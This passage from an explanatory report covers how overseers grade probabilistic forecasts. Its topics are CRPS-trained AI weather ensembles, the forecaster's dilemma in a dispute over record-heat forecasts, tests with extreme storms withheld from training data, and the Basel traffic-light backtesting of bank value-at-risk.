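Acting on a failed test can also do harm. In another of Dirkson and Buehner's simulations, the members' departures from normal were twice as large as they should have been. With the standard deviation of the real weather set to 1, the spread was 0.63 and the typical error was 1, so the ensemble looked overconfident. Adding random noise to the members widens the spread to 1, and the ensemble then passes both tests, but its error is still about 1. Halving every departure from normal instead reduces both spread and error to 0.32. They therefore recommend checking directly whether the forecasts have the right long-run mean and variance, and whether the members predict the outcome as well as they predict one another.

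### Why the first AI models were too smooth

The first generation of AI weather models couldn't have produced a good ensemble because developers trained them to minimise mean squared error, which favours blurred forecasts. Suppose 10 mm of rain will fall on one of two towns, with equal chances, and none on the other. A forecast of 10 mm for one town and none for the other is perfect half the time. The other half, it is wrong by 10 mm in both towns, a total squared error of 200, so its average is 100. A forecast of 5 mm for each town always scores 25 + 25 = 50, so training rewards it even though 5 mm can't fall on both towns.

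An ensemble of such models does badly on the spread-error test. If every member forecasts 5 mm for both towns, the spread is zero while the error is always 5 mm. In practice the members differ a little, but ensembles of models trained this way tended to have too little spread. An earlier AIFS, trained on squared error, lost more small-scale detail the further ahead it forecast.

Developers use two main solutions. The first is a diffusion model, such as Google DeepMind's GenCast, which learns to turn random noise into a realistic weather map through many small refinements. Different noise gives a different map, so the members keep their detail and differ from one another, but the model has to run many times for each forecast step. The second is to train the model directly on a version of the CRPS, as ECMWF did with AIFS ENS, so that it needs only one run per step. *AIFS ENS becomes operational*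 (Lang and Magnusson, 2025) reports that this approach was also more accurate than diffusion in ECMWF's tests. NVIDIA and Google DeepMind have since adopted it.

In training, version 1 made two forecasts from the same starting point with different random noise. For two members x₁ and x₂ and an outcome y, the penalty was approximately

½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The penalty is zero if the outcome lies between the two members, and otherwise the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. If a model's members are always identical, the penalty is always the full error. If the model scatters them very widely, both often land far from the outcome on the same side, which makes the penalty large. The average penalty is lowest when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome, which is the condition the spread-error test checks.

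If one member matches the outcome exactly, the formula gives a penalty of zero however far off the other member is. ECMWF fixed this flaw by mixing in 5% of the ordinary CRPS, which penalises the inaccurate member.

### When the training target is also the grade

ECMWF both trained and graded AIFS ENS with the CRPS, so Bröcker and colleagues' question about circularity applies. A good CRPS on new weather is still evidence of skill. But training with the CRPS doesn't discourage faults that the score fails to detect, and grading with the same score won't reveal them.

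The most important of these faults concerns how places relate to each other. In the two-town example, one ensemble puts the rain on the first town in half its members and on the second in the other half. Another decides each town's rain by a separate coin toss. Both give each town a 50% chance, so both get the same CRPS at each town. But the second implies a 25% chance that both towns flood, which would badly mislead an emergency service that covers them both. The CRPS is strictly proper for a single quantity, but *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting* (2026) points out that the score loses this property when developers add it up over a map.

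Models trained this way produce maps that are mostly, but not entirely, realistic. *WeatherNext 3* (2026), which describes a Google model, acknowledges that the training lets the model "cheat" on spatial structure to score better at individual points. Some of the model's rainfall maps contain faint hexagons, which match the shape of its internal grid. These hexagons are largely absent from its probabilities for individual places, so the usual scores would do little to reveal them.

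*FourCastNet 3* (2025), a paper on NVIDIA's rival model, reports a related fault in AIFS, which built up too much fine-scale variation. Lang and colleagues had also found this and reduced it by blurring part of the model's input at each step, though a slight excess remained in some fields.

For version 2, ECMWF dropped the blurring and changed the target instead. It adopted the method in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model* (2025), which scores both a smoothed version of each map and the remaining detail. In the two-town example, scoring the smoothed map would reveal the coin-tossing ensemble's error, because the average rain over both towns is always 5 mm but the average in the ensemble's members ranges from 0 to 10 mm.

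How heavily training weights each kind of error also determines where a model is less accurate. ECMWF gave the upper layers of the atmosphere little weight when training AIFS ENS, which was worse than the physics-based ensemble there. Carpenter, Wilson and colleagues counted errors in rare, intense rain up to three times as heavily when training HRRRCast, NOAA's AI model of storms over the United States, and its forecasts of heavy rain improved (*Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting*, 2026).

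An overseer therefore needs some checks that the developer hasn't trained on. The spread-error ratio is a good candidate, because it can get worse as the CRPS gets better. Among the variants *Vernier* tested, those with a better CRPS tended to have too little spread relative to their errors. But if developers also tune for the ratio, it will be less useful as an independent check.

The ground truth raises a similar problem because ECMWF grades forecasts partly against its own analyses, which it also used to train AIFS ENS. These analyses estimate the state of the atmosphere by combining observations with the physics-based model. At short lead times, AIFS ENS sometimes looked worse than the physics-based ensemble when ECMWF graded both against its analyses, but not when it graded them against measurements from weather stations and balloons. The analyses and the physics-based forecasts use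 the same model, so they probably share some errors.

### Current skill

ECMWF's AI ensemble, AIFS ENS, now outperforms its physics-based ensemble on most measures. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that its errors several days ahead are typically 5–15% lower. Its rain and snow forecasts are about 10% better, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. In a year of test forecasts up to February 2025, the improvement reached 25% for some variables above the surface. However, ECMWF found the physics-based ensemble better at forecasting tropical cyclone intensity and surface wind at stations. Kocsis and Baran found the same for surface wind.

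All these figures are for version 1. Before putting version 2 into service, ECMWF evaluated it on January to March 2026, a much shorter record than the one that supports the physics-based model.

### Running both systems

ECMWF reports headline scores each year to a committee of its member states. One is the share of temperature forecasts with a CRPS above 5°C, which tracks large errors that an average might hide. For the physics-based ensemble, that share has fallen from about 7% to 3% in 20 years. ECMWF also compares its ensemble with forecasts from an older system that it no longer upgrades. This baseline serves the same purpose as the statistical models in hurricane verification.

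The physics-based ensemble gives the overseer a second forecast to compare with the AI forecast in every case. Using this kind of comparison, Haiden and colleagues found that AI models' lead over physics-based models tends to shrink slowly unless developers retrain the AI models on recent data, because the physics-based models keep improving.

AIFS ENS also depends on the physics-based system for its starting conditions, so upgrading that system can make the AI forecasts worse. This happened when ECMWF started version 1 from the upgraded system's output. ECMWF therefore retrained the AI model on data from the new system and introduced both on the same day, after giving users about four weeks of test forecasts. This was sensible, but it changed both the predictor and its main comparison, so a change in the gap between them after May 2026 could come from either. ECMWF also stopped running four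 outside AI models that day, which leaves it with fewer comparisons.

Scores can miss faults that a forecaster would notice on a map. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* is a public list of these faults. It has included false features over mountains beyond day ten, blurred clouds, and tiny amounts of false rain or snow in deserts. The false rain is usually less than 0.1 mm in six hours, so it barely affects a score. But a ten-day total covers 40 such periods, so it could show as much as 4 mm in a place that stayed dry. ECMWF keeps old entries on the list, greyed out, for people who work with archived forecasts. These entries are useful to an overseer because a fault that ECMWF fixed in 2026 is still present in the 2025 record.

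### The AI Weather Quest

Forecasting three or four weeks ahead is much harder, and ECMWF tests its AI models publicly at that range. In its AI Weather Quest, teams submit probabilistic forecasts of temperature, pressure and rainfall every week, before the outcomes are known. ECMWF publishes the scores weekly and ranks the teams over 13-week periods.

Forty-two teams entered in the first year. ECMWF (2026) reports that a team led by Microsoft won the round from December 2025 to February 2026 by using AI to correct ECMWF's physics-based forecasts. A team from China came second at three weeks and third at four. Its method for rainfall took fewer than 100 lines of extra code and ran in under ten seconds on an ordinary computer. ECMWF's own team, using a version of AIFS, came third at three weeks and fourth at four, and was the best entry that did not use physics-based forecasts as input.

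ECMWF both runs the competition and competes in it, but because scores are public and updated weekly, it has little room to favour itself. Luck is a bigger concern, since each round covers only one season and its 13 weekly forecasts are not independent tests. With 42 teams and small gaps at the top, the winner of one round may not be the best forecaster. Staying near the top for several rounds is much stronger evidence of skill.

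## Record-breaking heat: a dispute about grading rare extremes

Good average scores don't guarantee good forecasts on the few days when a warning matters most. In 2026, two research teams graded AI models on record-breaking weather and reached opposite conclusions. In April, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics-based model predicted record heat, cold and wind better than five AI models did (*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*). In October, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found that two AI ensembles predicted record heat better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*). The teams tested different models, but much of the disagreement comes from differences in how they graded them.

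### Two designs

Both teams defined a heat record in nearly the same way. They found the highest temperature from 1979 to 2017 for each calendar month in each grid cell, about 28 km across, and counted any later temperature above that maximum as a record. The maximums came from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, which developers use to train most AI weather models. Wessel and colleagues also set a separate maximum for each hour they tested, so that an unusually warm night could break a record too.

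Zhang and colleagues tested models that make a single forecast: HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based model, and the AI models GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. They also tested versions of GraphCast and Pangu-Weather that ran on ECMWF's operational data. The forecasts covered land outside Antarctica in 2018 and 2020, up to ten days ahead. The 2020 data alone included 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, counting each grid cell and time separately. The team calculated each model's root mean square error on the record-breaking cases.

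Most of the AI models had smaller errors than HRES across all weather, but HRES had smaller errors on record-breaking events at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in the first few days. The AI models forecast too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. The team concluded that AI models have trouble going beyond the most extreme values in their training data, while HRES can do so because it is based on the laws of physics.

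Wessel and colleagues tested ensemble forecasts of land temperatures in 2022, made 12 to 120 hours ahead. They compared two AI ensembles, WeatherGen (an operational version of GenCast with 56 members) and WeatherNext 2 (64 members, trained on the CRPS), with ECMWF's 50-member physics-based ensemble. They also tested a version of the ECMWF ensemble corrected with a separate regression for each grid cell and lead time, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. All the forecasts started from ECMWF's operational data. The team graded the forecast probability of a record in every cell on every day, whether or not a record was set.

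| | Brier skill on records, 72 hours ahead | Records above every member | Records observed ÷ records expected from the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% | 0.97 |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% | about 0.95 |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% | 9–16% | 0.72 |
| Physics-based, raw | 0% (baseline) | 39–45% | 1.48 |

The ranges in the third column cover the different lead times. In the July 2022 European heatwave, for example, every member of the raw physics-based ensemble predicted too low a temperature for London at both 36 and 12 hours ahead, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial chance of temperatures near the one that occurred.

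### The forecaster's dilemma

The errors that favoured HRES came only from cases in which a record was broken. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) explains why this is a problem. If graders look only at cases in which an extreme event happened, the best strategy is to predict one every time.

Suppose records fall on 10 days out of 100. On 20 of the days there is an even chance of a record, and on the other 80 there is none. An honest forecaster states 50% on the 20 days and 0% on the rest. An alarmist states 100% every day. Their Brier scores are:

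| Days graded | Honest forecaster | Alarmist |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Only the 10 record days | 0.25 | 0 |

An alarmist who forecasts a record with 100% probability every day is useless but gets a perfect score on the record days. The Brier score is proper, meaning that forecasters do best by reporting their true probabilities, only if the grader counts every forecast.

Forecasts of a quantity have the same problem. In a simulation by Lerch and colleagues, one forecaster used the available information as well as possible, and an "extremist" added a large constant to each of those forecasts. The extremist's mean squared error was about ten times as large over all cases (6.96 against 0.67) but smaller among the highest 5% of outcomes (1.61 against 2.12). The effect is strong when outcomes are hard to predict and disappears when they are easy.

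*Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that sorting cases by outcome makes a calibrated forecaster seem to have underestimated the extremes, even if no cases are discarded. Sorting by forecast avoids this problem, so an overseer can check what happened on all the days when a model predicted a record, but should be wary of checking only what the model predicted on days when a record was set.

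The 2022 results table contains an example of the dilemma. Records exceeded every member of the corrected physics-based ensemble as rarely as they did for WeatherNext 2, but the corrected ensemble had much lower Brier skill. Records rarely exceeded all its members partly because it predicted too many of them, with only 72 occurring for every 100 that its probabilities implied. The contrast between 9–17% and 39–45% therefore can't establish by itself that WeatherNext 2 is the better forecaster. The Brier scores are better evidence because they also count false alarms.

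### Grading every case against a threshold

Fixing thresholds in advance can't be enough on its own to avoid the dilemma. Wessel and colleagues credit their fixed thresholds with avoiding it, but Zhang and colleagues also fixed theirs in advance. A fixed threshold lets the grader judge every forecast on whether the temperature will pass the same value, but the grader must also count the days when it didn't.

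The Brier score for that question ignores how far the temperature passed the threshold. The threshold-weighted CRPS includes this. The ordinary CRPS adds up the Brier penalties at every temperature, and the weighted version adds up only those above a chosen threshold t:

twCRPS(F, y) = ∫ₜ^∞ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Suppose the old record is 38°C and a forecaster gives equal chances to 37°C and 41°C. If the temperature reaches 41°C, the penalty is 0.25 per degree between 38 and 41, or 0.75 in total. If it reaches only 37°C, the penalty is again 0.75, because the forecaster gave a 50% chance to a record that didn't happen. An alarmist who always forecasts 41°C gets a penalty of 0 if the temperature reaches 41°C and 3 if it reaches only 37°C. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the alarmist's average penalty is 1.5 and the honest forecaster's is 0.75.

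On this score, WeatherNext 2 was 22–24% better than the raw physics-based ensemble at every threshold from the hottest tenth of days up to records. WeatherGen's advantage rose from 16% to 20% over the same range, and the corrected physics-based ensemble was 11–12% better than the raw one.

The weighted score is proper, but it can't make up for a shortage of extremes. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist had the worst weighted score, but the best possible forecaster and one who always stated the long-run distribution scored almost the same, at 0.018 and 0.019. The gap between those two was wider on the ordinary CRPS, where they scored 0.46 and 0.57. In further simulations, tests using weighted scores were generally no better at identifying the right forecaster than tests using ordinary scores. When there are few extremes, an overseer may learn more from ordinary scores,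 but only if skill on ordinary days carries over to extreme ones, which is the point in dispute.

Tail calibration is a separate check on whether users can trust the stated chances of extremes. It has two conditions. Temperatures must pass the threshold as often as the forecasts imply, and when they do, the amounts by which they pass it must also match the forecasts. If a forecaster repeatedly gives a 10% chance of passing 38°C and a 5% chance of passing 39°C, temperatures should pass 38°C on one day in ten and 39°C on half of those days. Only the first condition would catch an alarmist who doubled both probabilities.

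Both AI ensembles came close to meeting both conditions. The raw physics-based ensemble did not meet the first, since records were broken 48% more often than its forecasts implied. Its overall spread was also too small, and the observed temperature was above all its members far more often than below them. An overseer who checked calibration only for the hottest tenth of days would have seen a milder problem, because the excess there was 14%.

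### Averages and single simulations

Wessel and colleagues argue that the earlier study compared two different kinds of forecast. Single-forecast AI models trained on squared error, such as GraphCast, predict something close to the average of the possible outcomes, which is milder than the most extreme ones. HRES instead simulates one possible outcome in full.

Suppose that when the data indicate a record 40°C, the temperature reaches 40°C half the time and only 36°C the other half. A model that predicts the average forecasts 38°C every time, with a squared error of 4. A single simulation that predicts 40°C every time has a squared error of 0 on the record days and 16 on the others, an average of 8. The average is the better forecast overall, but the single simulation has the lower error if graders look only at the record days.

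This example works only because the simulation always leans towards heat. If it instead showed 36 or 40 at random, its squared error on record days would be 0 half the time and 16 the other half. That averages 8, so it would do worse than the average forecast on those days too. On any set of days chosen by outcome, the squared error of a random draw from the forecast distribution is, on average, the squared error of the distribution's mean plus the variance of the draw. HRES must therefore have won by exaggerating signs of heat or by having better information, not just by simulating a possible outcome.

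There is evidence that HRES leaned towards heat. It was warmer than the mean of ECMWF's own physics-based ensemble on more than 80% of records in 2022, whereas a random draw from that ensemble would be warmer only about half the time. It also had a much smaller error on records than that mean. HRES would therefore also have beaten a physics-based average on the measure Zhang and colleagues used, so that measure doesn't isolate the difference between AI and physics.

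In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) recalibrated GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, Fuxi and HRES before grading them, to separate exaggeration in the forecasts from the information they contained. They replaced each forecast with a distribution based on what happened after similar forecasts. If 40°C followed half of the 38°C forecasts, a forecast of 38°C became a 50% chance of 40°C. They then scored all cases in 2020 with the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast beat HRES on every kind of monthly record and at every lead time tested, which suggests that its forecasts contained useful information about records even when they were too mild.

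An overseer couldn't have used that information in real time, because the recalibration relied on outcomes from the test year. Fitting it to earlier years would have reduced every model's forecast probability of a record to zero, because its distributions contain only temperatures that have already occurred. The comparison also used a grid six times coarser than the original AI forecasts, which may have removed local detail that HRES predicts well.

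Biegert and colleagues also report a parallel study, with Zhang as a co-author, that tested the explanation more directly. It compared HRES with three AI models on monthly records in 2022, using the same starting data and ground truth for all four. Grading only the record cases favoured HRES. After recalibration, with all cases counted, HRES was still best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead. The AI models' errors on extremes were mostly missed records, while HRES's were mostly false alarms. The differences in ranking came mainly from calibration.

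Zhang and colleagues had anticipated the forecaster's dilemma and made their own checks. In one, they raised or lowered every forecast by varying amounts and compared the share of predicted records that occurred with the share of actual records that the model predicted. HRES did better than GraphCast at every lead time. This test is fairer to a model whose forecasts are too mild, because the adjustment can correct for that. However, they graded GraphCast against ERA5 and HRES against the operational analysis, ECMWF's real-time estimate of the weather.

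Another check selected cases by forecast, keeping only those in which both HRES and the operational GraphCast predicted a record. HRES again had smaller errors, even though that version of GraphCast had also been trained on data from 2016 to 2021, which includes the test year. However, there were far fewer cases, and the selection left out every record that GraphCast missed.

The pattern over lead times also supports Zhang and colleagues. A day or two ahead, there is little uncertainty to average away, so an average should be close to a single simulation. Yet HRES had its largest advantage at short lead times, and the parallel study found some of that advantage even after recalibration. HRES therefore probably had better information than the AI models of its generation about records a few days ahead.

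Their explanation, that AI forecasts have something like a cap near the most extreme training value, is less certain. They inferred it from how errors grew with the size of the record, but a perfect forecaster of the average would show the same pattern. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the best possible forecast has no cap, but on average it is one-third of the outcome. The average shortfall is therefore 1.3 for an outcome of 2 and 2 for an outcome of 3, and it grows in a straight line as outcomes get larger.

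They also expected AI ensembles to have similar trouble with unprecedented events, but Wessel and colleagues found otherwise for record heat. Their result covers only one year and one variable, and the raw physics-based ensemble was a weak baseline because its spread was too small. Compared with the corrected ensemble, WeatherNext 2's Brier score on records was about 12% better, half the headline figure. ECMWF has also improved the resolution of its physics-based ensemble since then.

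Success with heat does not carry over to every extreme. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested the same two kinds of AI ensemble on tropical cyclones in 2025. WeatherNext 2's underlying model forecast position better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for about 90% of the storms, but both AI ensembles tended to underestimate peak winds. The physics-based ensemble's average wind error stayed within 10%. Some underestimation is to be expected because the researchers chose only storms that had reached hurricane strength, but this selection applied equally to all three ensembles.

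The two heat studies give weather services practical advice that conflicts less than their titles suggest. Erich Fischer, one of Zhang's co-authors, called the April result a "warning shot" against replacing physics-based models too quickly, as quoted in Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*. A service could follow that advice by running both systems and still base its heat warnings mainly on an AI ensemble.

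### Disagreement about which records fell

Counting every case doesn't help if the ground truth has the wrong cases marked as records. Wessel and colleagues compared two standard sources, ERA5 and the operational analysis. For 2022, ERA5 contained 622,799 heat records and the operational analysis 795,818. Only 317,268 were in both, 51% of the ERA5 records and 40% of those in the operational analysis. Many of the others nearly matched, falling on similar days or in neighbouring cells. Agreement was higher for the hottest tenth of days, at 65% and 75%.

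Grid size explains part of the disagreement. ERA5 has a resolution of about 31 km and the operational analysis about 9 km, so they represent mountains and coasts differently. Both studies took the old records from ERA5 even when they graded forecasts against the operational analysis. If a valley is always 2°C warmer in the finer dataset, it will keep breaking its ERA5 record in fairly ordinary weather. This mismatch probably affected wind even more. For 2020, Zhang and colleagues counted 53,345 wind records in ERA5 and 338,235 in the operational analysis, more than six times as many. A model can predict many such "records" by reproducing the finer dataset's local features, without special skill at forecasting extremes.

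The rankings depended on which dataset served as ground truth. Both AI ensembles clearly beat the physics-based ensemble on record heat when graded against the operational analysis. When graded against ERA5, they were ahead at 84 hours but behind at 72. The AI ensembles had been trained partly on the operational analysis and tended to predict records that appeared only in that dataset, so these predictions counted as false alarms under ERA5. An earlier GenCast, trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020, beat the physics-based ensemble when graded against ERA5 but came last when graded against the operational analysis.

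One remedy is to correct the score for errors in the ground truth. Suppose a dataset omits half of all real records but contains no false ones, and a forecaster gives an 80% chance of a record. The Brier penalty should be 0.04 if a record fell and 0.64 if it didn't. But because of the omissions, the forecaster's average penalty when a record falls is (0.04 + 0.64)/2 = 0.34. The corrected score changes the penalty to −0.56 when the dataset shows a record and keeps it at 0.64 when it doesn't. The average penalty when a record falls is then (−0.56 + 0.64)/2 = 0.04, as it should be. The general formula also accounts for false records in the dataset.

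The overseer needs to know the error rates to do this. Wessel and colleagues estimated them by treating each dataset in turn as the truth and the other as an imperfect copy. They let the rates vary with the forecast, because a model trained on a dataset tends to share its errors. Varying the rates this way makes the score correct on average but no longer proper. They report that the AI ensembles scored better whichever dataset they treated as the truth.

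That result is puzzling. If ERA5 is the truth, the corrected score should roughly match the score calculated directly against ERA5, which favoured the physics-based ensemble for records at 72 hours. The team estimated error rates for ten broad bands of forecast probability, which may be too coarse for events this rare. The correction also becomes unreliable when the two datasets agree on too few events.

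Weather stations are a better way to settle the dispute. The team graded the forecasts against 5,778 stations and compared each station's temperature with its own history, so a mismatch between datasets couldn't create false records. WeatherNext 2's Brier score for records was 10% better than the physics-based ensemble's at 72 hours and 19% better at 84 hours. WeatherGen's was 7% and 16% better at the same lead times. The stations are not fully independent, since ECMWF uses their readings to produce both datasets, but neither AI model was trained directly on those readings.

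The AI ensembles did better than the physics-based one at stations, though by a smaller margin than the 24% at 72 hours on the grid. Both kinds of model still missed many station records, with 50–52% above every member of the AI ensembles and 62–63% above every member of the physics-based one.

### Removing the strongest storms from the training data

A local heat record may still fall within the range of an AI model's training data. The heat in London in July 2022 was unprecedented there but would have been unremarkable in southern Spain, and the model's training data included Spanish summers. The success of AI ensembles on record heat therefore doesn't show how well they would forecast an event stronger than any in their training data for any location.

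Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing strong storms from a model's training data. They trained FourCastNet, an earlier relative of NVIDIA's FourCastNet 3, on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data. For another, they removed every moment when pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa. This cut a quarter of the data, including roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For a control version, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. For two more versions, they removed strong storms from only the North Atlantic or only the western Pacific. They trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

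The full and control versions predicted the storms' intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. The version trained without strong cyclones stopped strengthening storms soon after they passed the limit of its training data. When a forecast began with a storm already beyond that limit, this version weakened it. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, all 255 of its forecasts, from different starting conditions and training runs, kept the storm well short of Category 5, so their spread did not indicate the danger.

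An overseer who relied on ordinary verification would have missed this, because the version without strong storms was about as accurate as the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the tracks of strong cyclones.

The versions trained without one basin's storms did much better. They predicted strengthening in that basin, with many storms falling well below 970 hPa, roughly the level of Category 5 in ERA5. They had evidently learned from strong storms elsewhere. The version without strong tropical cyclones was trained on plenty of equally deep storms outside the tropics, but those work differently and didn't help. Real cases fit this pattern. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, and *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* attributes such successes to similar events in other regions. Learning from other regions may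 also explain how AI ensembles predict record heat.

The experiment used one older model that makes single forecasts, so it doesn't prove that every AI model has this limit. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a newer generative model. Its developers withheld the most extreme storms from its training data, and it still produced rainstorms longer and more intense than any it had trained on. But generating a plausible extreme storm is easier than predicting when a particular storm will become extreme. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which learned partly from an archive of past storms, doesn't show whether newer models have the limit either.

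Withholding data and retraining is still the most direct test. It lets researchers treat a known event as if it had no precedent, but retraining costs money and requires access to the training data, which an outside overseer often lacks. The test also works only for kinds of events that have happened at least a few times, since researchers need real cases to grade the forecasts against.

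## Bank risk models: how regulators grade predictions they did not make

Bank supervisors have graded forecasts of rare losses since the late 1990s, and a bank whose forecasts fail must hold more capital. The forecast is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a bank's trading portfolio should exceed on only 1% of days. Supervisors would struggle to produce a better figure themselves. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, note that a large portfolio can contain tens of thousands of positions and depend on several thousand prices and interest rates. Supervisors therefore let the bank use its own model, and they count the exceedances, the days when the loss was larger than VaR.

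Bankers call this backtesting, but the bank states each figure before the day's trading, so the answer can't leak into the forecast.

### The traffic-light rule

The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, set out the rule in its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). A bank must hold capital equal to a multiple of its VaR, normally three. Every quarter, the supervisor counts the exceedances in the previous 250 trading days, about a year, and raises the multiple if there are too many. The capital must cover ten days of losses, but the count uses one-day figures because a bank's positions change too much in ten days for a fair comparison.

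If days are independent and the true chance of an exceedance is p, the chance of exactly k exceedances follows the binomial distribution:

P(k) = C(250, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ

C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. The table gives the results for a correct model and for one whose losses exceed VaR twice as often as they should:

| Exceedances | Zone | Multiple | Chance if true rate is 1% | Chance if true rate is 2% |
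|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 89.2% | 43.9% |
| 5 | Yellow | 3.40 | 6.7% | 17.7% |
| 6 | Yellow | 3.50 | 2.7% | 14.8% |
| 7 | Yellow | 3.65 | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| 8 | Yellow | 3.75 | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| 9 | Yellow | 3.85 | 0.1% | 3.6% |
| 10 or more | Red | 4.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% |

The Committee chose the increases to roughly correct the forecast. Five exceedances in 250 days is a rate of 2%. If profits and losses follow a normal distribution, the loss a bank exceeds on 1% of days is about 14% larger than the loss it exceeds on 2% of days, and raising the multiple from 3 to 3.4 makes up the difference.

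In the yellow zone, the higher multiple applies unless the bank can show that its model is sound. For example, the bank could count exceedances separately for each trading unit and explain each one. The Basel Committee regarded calculation errors and misreported positions as much more serious than a burst of volatility that nearly all models would have missed. In the red zone, it wanted the increase to be automatic, with exceptions only after a major shift in how markets behave and only "under the most extraordinary circumstances".

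### How many days reveal a fault

A correct model leaves the green zone 11% of the time, and a model with twice the intended exceedance rate, 2%, stays in it 44% of the time. Moving the pass mark reduces one of these errors only by increasing the other. If the yellow zone began at seven exceedances, only 1.4% of correct models would fail, but 76% of models with a 2% rate would pass. Over ten separate yearly tests, about two-thirds of correct models would leave the green zone at least once. The Committee created a yellow zone instead of a single pass mark because it knew such errors would occur.

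The rule is much better at detecting large faults. A model with a true rate of 5% stays green only 0.5% of the time.

To detect a doubled rate reliably, a supervisor needs a longer record. If the model is right, the expected number of exceedances in n days is np, and luck typically moves the count by about √(np). If the true rate is 2p, the expected number is 2np, and luck moves it by about √(2np). To limit both kinds of mistake to 5%, the pass mark must be 1.645 typical deviations above np and 1.645 typical deviations below 2np. This requires

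np ≥ 1.645 × (√(np) + √(2np))

which works out as np of about 16. The record must be long enough for a correct model to produce about 16 exceedances. At a rate of 1%, that takes 1,600 trading days, or more than six years. For a loss that the bank should exceed on 5% of days, a little over a year is enough. At 0.1% it takes more than 60 years, by which time the bank will have replaced the model many times.

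### What the multiples reward

The penalties can also be too small to cancel the capital a bank saves by understating its risk. Suppose again that profits and losses follow a normal distribution, and that a bank reports as its VaR the loss it expects to exceed on 2% of days instead of 1%. Its stated VaR is then 12% too low. With the probabilities in the table, its multiple averages 3.32 in the long run, compared with 3.05 for an honest bank, so it holds 0.883 × 3.32 = 2.93 times its true VaR, about 4% less capital than the honest bank. Because the multiple cannot exceed 4, a bank that reported half its true VaR would hold at most twice its true VaR, about a third less than the honest bank.

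Unlike a proper scoring rule, the multiples alone therefore reward a false forecast. Most of the deterrent has to come from the supervisor's power to forbid the use of a model and from the extra scrutiny that comes with the yellow zone.

### Exceedances that come together

Counting exceedances also ignores when they happen. Ten in 1,000 days is exactly right for a 1% figure, but if all ten fall in one month, the model failed when the bank most needed it. Peter Christoffersen, an econometrician, published a test for this in 1998. It compares two explanations of the record. In one, the chance of an exceedance is the same every day. In the other, it is different on the day after an exceedance. The test statistic is

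LR = 2 × ln(likelihood with two rates / likelihood with one rate)

If exceedances are independent, LR is above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. If four of the ten exceedances came the day after another, the chance of an exceedance was 40% on the day after one and 0.6% on other days. LR is then about 25, so the model clearly fails the test even though it had exactly the expected number of exceedances. Adding LR to a similar statistic for the count tests the count and independence together.

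Christoffersen's test detects dependence only from one day to the next, so it can miss exceedances that come every third day during a crisis. Researchers therefore also test whether the gaps between exceedances are too irregular. Neither test works when there are very few exceedances.

A bank could pass the joint test without knowing anything about its risks. It could state an impossibly large loss on 99 days out of 100 and, on the remaining day, chosen at random, a figure so low that the actual loss was certain to exceed it. Both the number and the timing of the exceedances would be right. The capital rule makes this prohibitively expensive, because a bank must hold capital against every large figure it states.

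### Passing by caution

When researchers first obtained banks' own forecasts, they found too few exceedances. Berkowitz and O'Brien examined six large US banks from January 1998 to March 2000. Each bank should have had around five exceedances in about 500 trading days, but only one had more than three. At four of the banks, the average VaR ranged from 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss that the bank actually exceeded on 1% of days.

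The Canadian record was even more extreme. *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?* (Pérignon, Deng and Wang, 2008) found two exceedances in 7,354 trading days at Canada's six largest banks, where correct models would have produced about 74. It estimated that the banks overstated their risk by 19% to 79%.

Some of this apparent caution came from how banks recorded outcomes. Many compared VaR, which covers only losses on existing positions, with profits that also included fees and the day's new trades. If a bank with a VaR of $10 million loses $12 million on its positions but earns $3 million in fees, it records a loss of $9 million and the exceedance is not counted. Frésard, Pérignon and Wilhelmsson, in *The Pernicious Effects of Contaminated Data in Risk Management*, found that a large share of US and international banks tested their models on such data. The remedy, which US rules now require,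 is to calculate what the previous evening's portfolio would have gained or lost if nobody had traded.

Banks also overstated risk by adding up the VaRs of separate business lines as if all of them would have their worst day together. Manganelli (2001), in *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"*, suggested that banks also overstate risk because supervisors penalise them only for understating it. Although the arithmetic of the multiples favours understatement, a bank that fears losing permission to use its model, or the embarrassment of a yellow zone, may willingly pay for a margin of safety.

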